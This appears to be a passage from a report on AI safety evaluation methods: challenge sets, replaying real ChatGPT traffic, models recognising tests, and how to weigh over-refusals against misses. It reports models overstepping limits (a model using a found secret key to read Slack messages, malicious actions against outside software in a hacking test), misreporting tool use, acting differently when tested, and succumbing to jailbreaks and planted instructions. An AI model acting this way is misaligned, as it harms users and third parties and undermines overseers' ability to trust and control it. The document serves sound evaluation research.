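| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 70.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Non-violent crime | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the harassment cases. From a sample of ordinary conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's responses would violate OpenAI's harassment policy, a rate about 320 times lower. Both figures can be right because most ordinary conversations don't involve situations where a model might produce harassment.

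Cases labelled "challenging" aren't always hard. Three of the four models passed every extremism case. GPT-5.5's lower score for hate doesn't show that it was less safe, because OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

OpenAI's newer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and contains a more extreme example. OpenAI told attacker models to find jailbreaks that worked on earlier GPT models, then tested several models on a fixed set of those jailbreaks. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted.

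| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

A year earlier, GPT-5's reasoning model had resisted at least 99.5% of the attacks in every category of an older jailbreak test. GPT-5.6 Sol faced attacks designed to beat models like it, so the two results don't mean it was easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.

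### Cases chosen because a model failed

Suppose a developer sends 10,000 requests to a model. The model fails half the time on 100 of them and 1% of the time on the other 9,900. On a single pass, it will fail on about 50 of the first group and 99 of the second. The developer puts these 149 requests in a challenge set.

If the same model tries the 149 requests again, it will fail about 25 of the 50 and one of the 99. It will then pass about 83% of the set, even though it hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A new model that was exactly as safe would pass about the same share, which would look like a large improvement because the old model originally failed every case.

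Developers can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old model and comparing the new scores. OpenAI's cards appear to do this, since they give results from the latest versions of older models.

But a second run doesn't remove all the bias. Suppose models J and K are equally safe, each failing consistently on 1% of requests, and their weaknesses are unrelated. On a test built from J's failures, J scores zero and K scores about 99%, so J looks far less safe. A test built from K's failures reverses the scores.

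This may explain part of Astra's lead on the jailbreak test. Some of the lead is probably real, because half the attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data. Astra also did better on 1,810 attacks collected by an outside company, Gray Swan. These attacks plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Within 15 attempts, an estimated 8.5% of them succeeded against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Astra's failure rate was about a third of Sol's, compared with about a 35th on the high-risk biology jailbreaks. The two tests use different kinds of attack, so selection may account for only some of that contrast.

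### Replaying real conversations

A developer can instead test a new model on conversations that nobody selected for difficulty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that point and delete the old model's reply. The new model writes a replacement, and a language model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of tools. The share of flagged replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see whether the forecast was right.

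The study used about 1.3 million conversations, stripped of identifying details, from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

Four releases give three changes from one model to the next. OpenAI's challenge set covers nine of the 20 categories, so there were 27 cases in which both methods could predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common:

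| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Challenge set right |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| By less than that | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Simulation did much better than the challenge set on large changes, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. Three of the challenge set's six errors on large changes concerned extremism. Every model had passed every extremism case, so the set predicted no change, but the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, simulation would score 9 of 10 on large changes and the challenge set 7 of 10, a difference too small to settle much. The extremism errors still matter, because a test that every model passes can't predict that the next model will be worse.

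### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues also forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. To get comparable forecasts from the challenge set, they took each category's scores and real rates for the three earlier models, fitted a line to the logarithms and read off GPT-5.4's rate. A third forecast simply assumed that GPT-5.2's rates would not change. These are some of the results, per 100,000 responses:

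| | Actual rate | Simulation | Challenge set | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Made-up facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

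The challenge set was least accurate for non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, the two categories in which GPT-5.4 had passed every case. Simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories that both methods covered. If the methods were equally good, an average advantage this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

That figure reflects two changes the researchers made after GPT-5.4's release. They improved their simulation before looking at the outcomes, and they corrected an error in the challenge-set forecasts after looking. With the forecasts they registered before release, the corresponding probability was 13%.

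Simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The researchers scored the forecasts by log loss, which here gives common misbehaviours far more influence than rare ones. Simulation underestimated made-up facts and would have won without that category. Without its success on lying about tools, it would have lost by about two and a half times as much. The score does not account for severity, so a large error about extremism hardly affected the result.

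Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer in only 3 of the other 9. Some contrast of this kind was almost inevitable, because a forecast of no change is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts simulation's median error at a factor of 1.5. Nobody knows before release which group a category will be in.

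A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often forecasts of large changes come true. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rates, simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in eight of the 20 categories. Four of these changes happened, and a fifth was in the right direction but slightly smaller. In the other three (harassment, made-up facts and calculator hacking), simulation forecast a fall but the rate rose, so all three errors would have falsely reassured the developer. The researchers judged direction by comparing one simulation with another, which can cancel any bias that both share.

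The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for information. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The largest errors persisted, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed one likely cause, different software for generating replies. Changes in traffic still matter. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during those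 periods.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, which is better than guessing. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and came from people using ChatGPT, so they may be a worse guide to other companies' models.

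### The rarest failure a replay can find

OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for must be more common than that to be detected. Williams and colleagues assumed that an automated audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 should appear about 20 times, and the chance of fewer than ten appearances is about 0.5%. They set that chance so low to allow for as many as ten new kinds at once.

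There is little evidence on whether the audit is that sensitive. The only important new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in this period was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release, but the researchers established this only afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common.

A replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

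### When models recognise a test

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. They found such thoughts in 62% of runs on tests for scheming, 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

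These results don't count against every challenge set, because the six groups did not include the one OpenAI compared with simulation. That set consists of real conversations, and OpenAI says that tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem, so recognition is an unlikely explanation for the set's 7 of 13.

Simulation is harder to disguise when the model is an agent, because each step depends on files, websites and other programs. But an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues gave another language model the original records and a copy of the code, and had it simulate the tools' replies. In a test with GPT-5.5, a judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the records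 and code, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

The disguise worked less well for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, and a newer judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. (The original traffic came from several models, so the last figure isn't a strict comparison.)

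Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed awareness of being evaluated, Astra received about 57% fewer. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still could.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly prohibited using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test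 overstates the danger. But other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that it is in a test is a poor safeguard.

### What hard cases are for

The best defence of challenge sets is that they were never meant to forecast ordinary behaviour. A replay produces a single figure that combines how often a kind of case occurs with how often the model gets it wrong, and this works only if such cases turn up in the sample. A challenge set supplies the cases, so it can measure how likely the model is to get them wrong, however rarely they occur.

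Suppose one conversation in ten million contains a serious request for help with a nerve agent, and the model helps with 5% of such requests. A replay of 1.3 million conversations has a 12% chance of containing at least one such request and less than a 1% chance of containing one where the model helps. A test with 200 such requests would produce about ten failures. The test wouldn't show how often people make these requests, but the harm could be so great that the developer should fix the problem at any plausible frequency.

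Past traffic is also a poor guide to what attackers will do, because they change their methods when a new model appears. Williams and colleagues accept that a model's new abilities may create risks that old conversations don't reveal. OpenAI describes simulation as a supplement to red-teaming and tests of severe cases.

A test that contains difficult cases can still predict how much a model will improve. For GPT-5, OpenAI tested sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, on messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. GPT-5's main model scored 64% lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o. In early real use, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. This is a single example, but the test predicted both the direction and the rough size of the change.

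A model that scores perfectly on a hard test may still misbehave on ordinary tasks. In one of OpenAI's tests, models worked on extremely difficult hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But Astra still overstepped its authority in the replay of ordinary coding tasks. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, for example, it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without clear permission. The replay suggested that serious misbehaviour had roughly halved, even though the hacking test suggested that Astra had stopped crossing such boundaries.

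The methods therefore suit different questions:

| Question | Method | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| How often will a known misbehaviour occur in ordinary use? | Replay recent conversations | Rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages |
| Has a new kind of misbehaviour appeared? | Audit the replayed conversations | Reliably, anything rarer than about 1 in 35,000 |
| Has the new model stopped making the old one's mistakes? | Challenge set built from those mistakes | Whether it makes new ones |
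| Will the model fail when someone makes a dangerous request or attacks it? | Tests of severe cases and red-teaming | How often that will happen |

Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards, as importance weights do. That would extend the first two methods to rarer failures, but not to requests that nobody has made yet.

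## Should results be one weighted score, a worst case or a table?

A developer who replays old conversations, runs challenge sets and hires red-teamers ends up with dozens of figures but has to make one decision about release. The developer can add the figures up, weighting each error by its severity, or report only the result for the worst-performing group of cases. A third option is to report the tail mean, which is the average severity within the worst fraction of cases. A fourth is to publish a table with no total. The choice among these options can change which system looks best, even when everyone agrees on the test results.

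### Two systems under four rules

Suppose system A misses 2% of harmful requests and blocks 8% of harmless ones, while system B misses 4% and blocks 2%. Each handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A makes 2 misses and 792 false alarms, and B makes 4 misses and 198 false alarms.

| Rule | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 992 | 598 | B |
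| Worst group, by error rate | 8% | 4% | B |
| Worst group, by harm per request | 2 | 4 | A |
| Tail mean, worst 1% | 2.98 | 4.96 | A |
| Tail mean, worst 10% | 0.99 | 0.60 | B |
| Table with no total | 2% missed, 8% blocked | 4% missed, 2% blocked | Up to the reader |

The two groups here are the harmful requests and the harmless ones.

### The break-even weight

Total harm is the best rule for an operator who knows the costs and the base rate, because it measures what the operator wants to reduce. But another operator may have different costs or traffic, and someone who sees only 992 and 598 can't tell whether those differences would reverse the result.

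An evaluator can solve this by also reporting the break-even weight, which is how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss has to be for the two systems to tie. A's false positive rate is 6 percentage points higher than B's, and its miss rate is 2 points lower. With a base rate of π, the break-even weight is

(6/2) × (1 − π)/π

| Share of requests that are harmful | A is better if a miss is worse than |
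|---|---|
| 50% | 3 false alarms |
| 10% | 27 false alarms |
| 1% | 297 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 2,997 false alarms |

A's developer could truthfully report that, on a balanced test, A is better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who relied on that figure could easily choose the wrong system if only 1% of requests were harmful.

The break-even weight needs an error margin too. If the miss rates come from 1,000 harmful requests per system, the 95% interval for the 2-point difference runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. At a base rate of 1%, the break-even weight could be from about 170 to 1,170, even if the false positive rates are exact. People who put the ratio at 10 or 100 should still choose B, but someone who puts it at 1,000 can no longer be sure that A is better.

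If one system makes fewer of both kinds of error, it is better at any weight. If misses differ in severity, one weight isn't enough, but the evaluator can fix the less disputed weights and report the break-even value of the most disputed one.

### The choices inside a total

Reynolds's July 2026 paper on adversarial pragmatics concerns cases where a model has to work out whether a piece of text is really an instruction. He argues that combining over-refusals and unsafe answers into one number requires deciding how bad one is compared with the other and assuming what share of requests are unsafe. He therefore denies that the separate results contain a universal safety score. If a decision-maker supplies weights for the two errors and a share of unsafe requests for a particular deployment, Reynolds considers this a new use of the test that needs its own evidence.

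The first part of the argument is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. The second part applies to tables as well as totals. Leaving out the total removes the hidden weights, but a reader who uses a table to choose a system still assumes that the error rates will hold in deployment.

A total can also hide large differences between test cases, as it did in Reynolds's small pilot. He gave three models eight pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair called for different behaviour, such as a command from the user and the same command quoted on a web page. The models handled both prompts correctly in 12 of 24 attempts. But all three models passed the same three pairs and failed the same three others, so the 50% pass rate describes most of the pairs poorly.

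In another case, a model refused to reveal a secret code but repeated it while explaining its refusal. Reynolds counts this as a refusal on one criterion and a leak on another, and a single verdict would leave out one of these results. He wrote the prompts and graded the answers himself, so the pilot illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Most safety benchmarks don't give readers enough information to calculate expected harm. Most of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on pass-or-fail rates. Of the 36 that grade severity, 22 base the levels on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason for them. Readers often can't tell whether each level is slightly worse than the last or ten times as bad. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out, and most results have no confidence interval.

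Yu and colleagues made a rough estimate of harm by combining failure rates with estimates of how common and how costly each failure is. They put the annual liability of a medium-sized platform at around $10,000, but that figure depends on assumptions about severity that a reader might reject. A reader can calculate a break-even weight from pass-or-fail rates alone, provided the benchmark reports harmful and harmless requests separately.

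### The worst group

Reporting the worst group's result makes most sense when nobody knows how common each group will be. If a system fails on at most 5% of requests in every group, its overall failure rate can't exceed 5% under any mix of those groups. Reporting the worst group also protects small groups, such as the patients without chest drains, whose missed diagnoses had little effect on the average.

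The main weakness of a worst-case score is noise, since the worst group is often one of the smallest. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 groups with 50 requests each, and the true failure rate is 4% in all of them. By chance, the worst group will on average appear to fail about 10% of the time. With 500 requests per group, that figure would fall to about 6%. A developer who tested more groups, or smaller ones, would therefore tend to report a worse result for an equally safe system.

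Reynolds had planned to use a rule with the same flaw. He would measure how much a model's behaviour changed when the authority behind an instruction changed, then subtract the largest change caused by irrelevant edits. He later replaced the largest change with the average, because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Evaluators can correct for noise by estimating all the groups together, which pulls extreme results towards the average. Reynolds did this when he hid the expected answers from three language-model judges. One judge's agreement with Reynolds's own labels fell by 16.7 percentage points, but the joint estimate of the fall was 9.7 points, with an interval that included zero. This method can also make a dangerous group look safer than it is, so when failures could be severe, it is better to test the worst group again on new cases.

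Scoring each system by its worst group can also mislead. If the score is an error rate, A's 8% of blocked harmless requests looks worse than B's 4% of missed harmful ones, however much harm a miss does. Measuring harm per request accounts for that harm, but A would then beat B even if it blocked every harmless request, because its harm per harmless request would be only 1.

### The tail mean

A tail mean is most useful when two systems do about equally well on average but one occasionally fails very badly. Reynolds cites experiments in which adding irrelevant text to questions improved some of a model's answers and worsened others. The changes largely averaged out, but answers to the worst-affected questions became much less reliable. A tail mean, such as the average change within the worst tenth of questions, would have shown this.

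The weakness is that somebody has to choose the fraction, which can decide the result. In the example, the worst 1% is 100 requests. For A, these are its 2 misses and 98 of its false alarms, so the other 694 false alarms don't count. The worst 10% includes every error that either system made, so it gives the same ranking as total harm. The systems tie at 4%. An evaluator can therefore favor A by reporting the worst 1% or B by reporting the worst 10%.

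The fraction is a hidden weight, much like the base rate in a total. At 100%, the tail mean is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks, the mean approaches the single worst case. A small fraction also leaves few cases to compare. If the example were a real test, A's lead at 1% would depend on 2 misses against 4, which could easily be chance.

### A table with no total

A table works best for a public report whose readers face different consequences from errors and different mixes of requests. It also shows immediately whether one system is better in every row, in which case nobody needs weights.

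With a table, somebody still has to decide whether to release the system. Without stated weights, people may add up the rows in their heads or quote only the ones they like. A long table makes selective quoting easy. AIR-Bench has 314 risk categories. If two equally safe models were compared in each category at the usual 5% significance level, about 16 differences could look significant by chance, and each developer could probably find a few in its favour.

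A short table with both error rates, the likely base rate and the break-even weight avoids most of these problems. Readers can see the separate results and what they would have to believe to prefer either system.

### What outsiders cannot check

Readers can apply their own weights only to evidence that a developer has published. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker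 than the public evidence suggested.

In METR's view, someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought too well of the monitoring. Outsiders can't examine those examples to judge how serious they were or whether METR gave them too much weight. The reviewers themselves relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed before publication.

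The wording of a risk report can also prevent readers from checking it. Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and an 80% chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a risk of 0.2%. Another reader who also accepts the report might take it to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a risk of 2%, ten times as high.

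Giving evaluators more access may not give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so without seeing it, outsiders can't form their own view on the points where judgement mattered most.

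The same data informed METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR described every redaction that was important to that conclusion, but readers still can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves.

Anthropic reasonably argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information should stay secret because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead of making all its safety information public, the company has given a METR team access similar to an employee's.

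Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this isn't enough, because outsiders have to trust that evaluators aren't lying but shouldn't also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would also help outsiders tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible and notes that a METR investigation she worked on described its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code.

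Evaluators can at least state whether redactions affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that redactions did not affect its conclusions except where noted. Developers could go further by publishing the number of incidents at each severity level, even if they kept the details secret. Readers could then weight the counts themselves, although they would still have to trust the severity grades.

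### Who should set the weights

Developers know the most about how their systems fail, but they profit from releasing those systems and hear more from customers than from other people who might be harmed. A student whose question about snake venom is blocked can complain or switch to another chatbot, but the victim of a poisoning may never have used one. A developer that asked only its users how bad each error is would probably give misses too little weight.

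Regulators can represent people who aren't customers, and they can enforce a limit. But they depend on developers for much of their evidence. A single ratio for weighing false alarms against missed dangers also wouldn't suit every use, because a false alarm does more harm when a doctor urgently needs an answer about a poison than when someone is writing a crime novel.

People affected by a system can say how bad its errors would be for them. Yu and colleagues recommend involving outsiders in benchmark design, partly because they may notice harms that developers overlook. The controllers' severity ratings in the air traffic study show that people who do a job can supply usable weights. But affected people disagree, as the prostate patients did, and those who volunteer may not represent the rest.

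In a related argument, Cotra says that a catastrophe would also harm scientists outside AI companies, but that they gain much less than the companies' employees from faster development. She expects standards written with their help to trade off safety and speed very differently.

Different groups can set different numbers. Operators are best placed to measure the base rate, and affected people to judge severity. Regulators can set a limit on severe failures that developers may not exceed, even if they reduce false alarms. If the groups still disagree about the cost ratio, they need to settle it only when their estimates fall on both sides of the break-even weight, which is 297 at a base rate of 1%.

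### Fixing the weights before the test

If developers choose weights after seeing the results, each can pick the rule that favours its own system. A's developer could use a balanced test and count a miss as five false alarms, while B's developer could use a base rate of 1% and count a miss as 100 false alarms. Both calculations would be correct, but each would rank its developer's own system first. To prevent this, an evaluator should publish the base rate, the weights, the groups and any tail fraction before the test.

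The right answers also need to be protected from changes by people who have seen the models' responses. One of Reynolds's prompts gave models two conflicting instructions and then told them to follow "the previous instruction". He expected them to point out the ambiguity, but two models followed the first instruction and the other followed the second. This made him doubt his expected answer, but he didn't change it because he had already seen the responses. He left the decision to reviewers who won't see them.

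A rule fixed in advance can still be bad. Reynolds had planned to count an effect only if the lower end of its 95% interval was above 0.20. If the true effect were 0.25 and the standard error 0.05, only estimates above about 0.30 would pass, so every reported success would exaggerate the effect. Reynolds noticed the flaw and dropped the rule before collecting any data for that study. An evaluator who finds such a mistake after the test can report results under both the old rule and the new one, as OpenAI's researchers did with their forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour.

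Publishing the weights early also does little to restrain a developer who already knows how its models tend to fail. If they rarely miss a harmful request but often block harmless ones, the developer can commit to a high weight on misses long before the test and still choose weights that favor its models. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore set the weights, or at least approve them.
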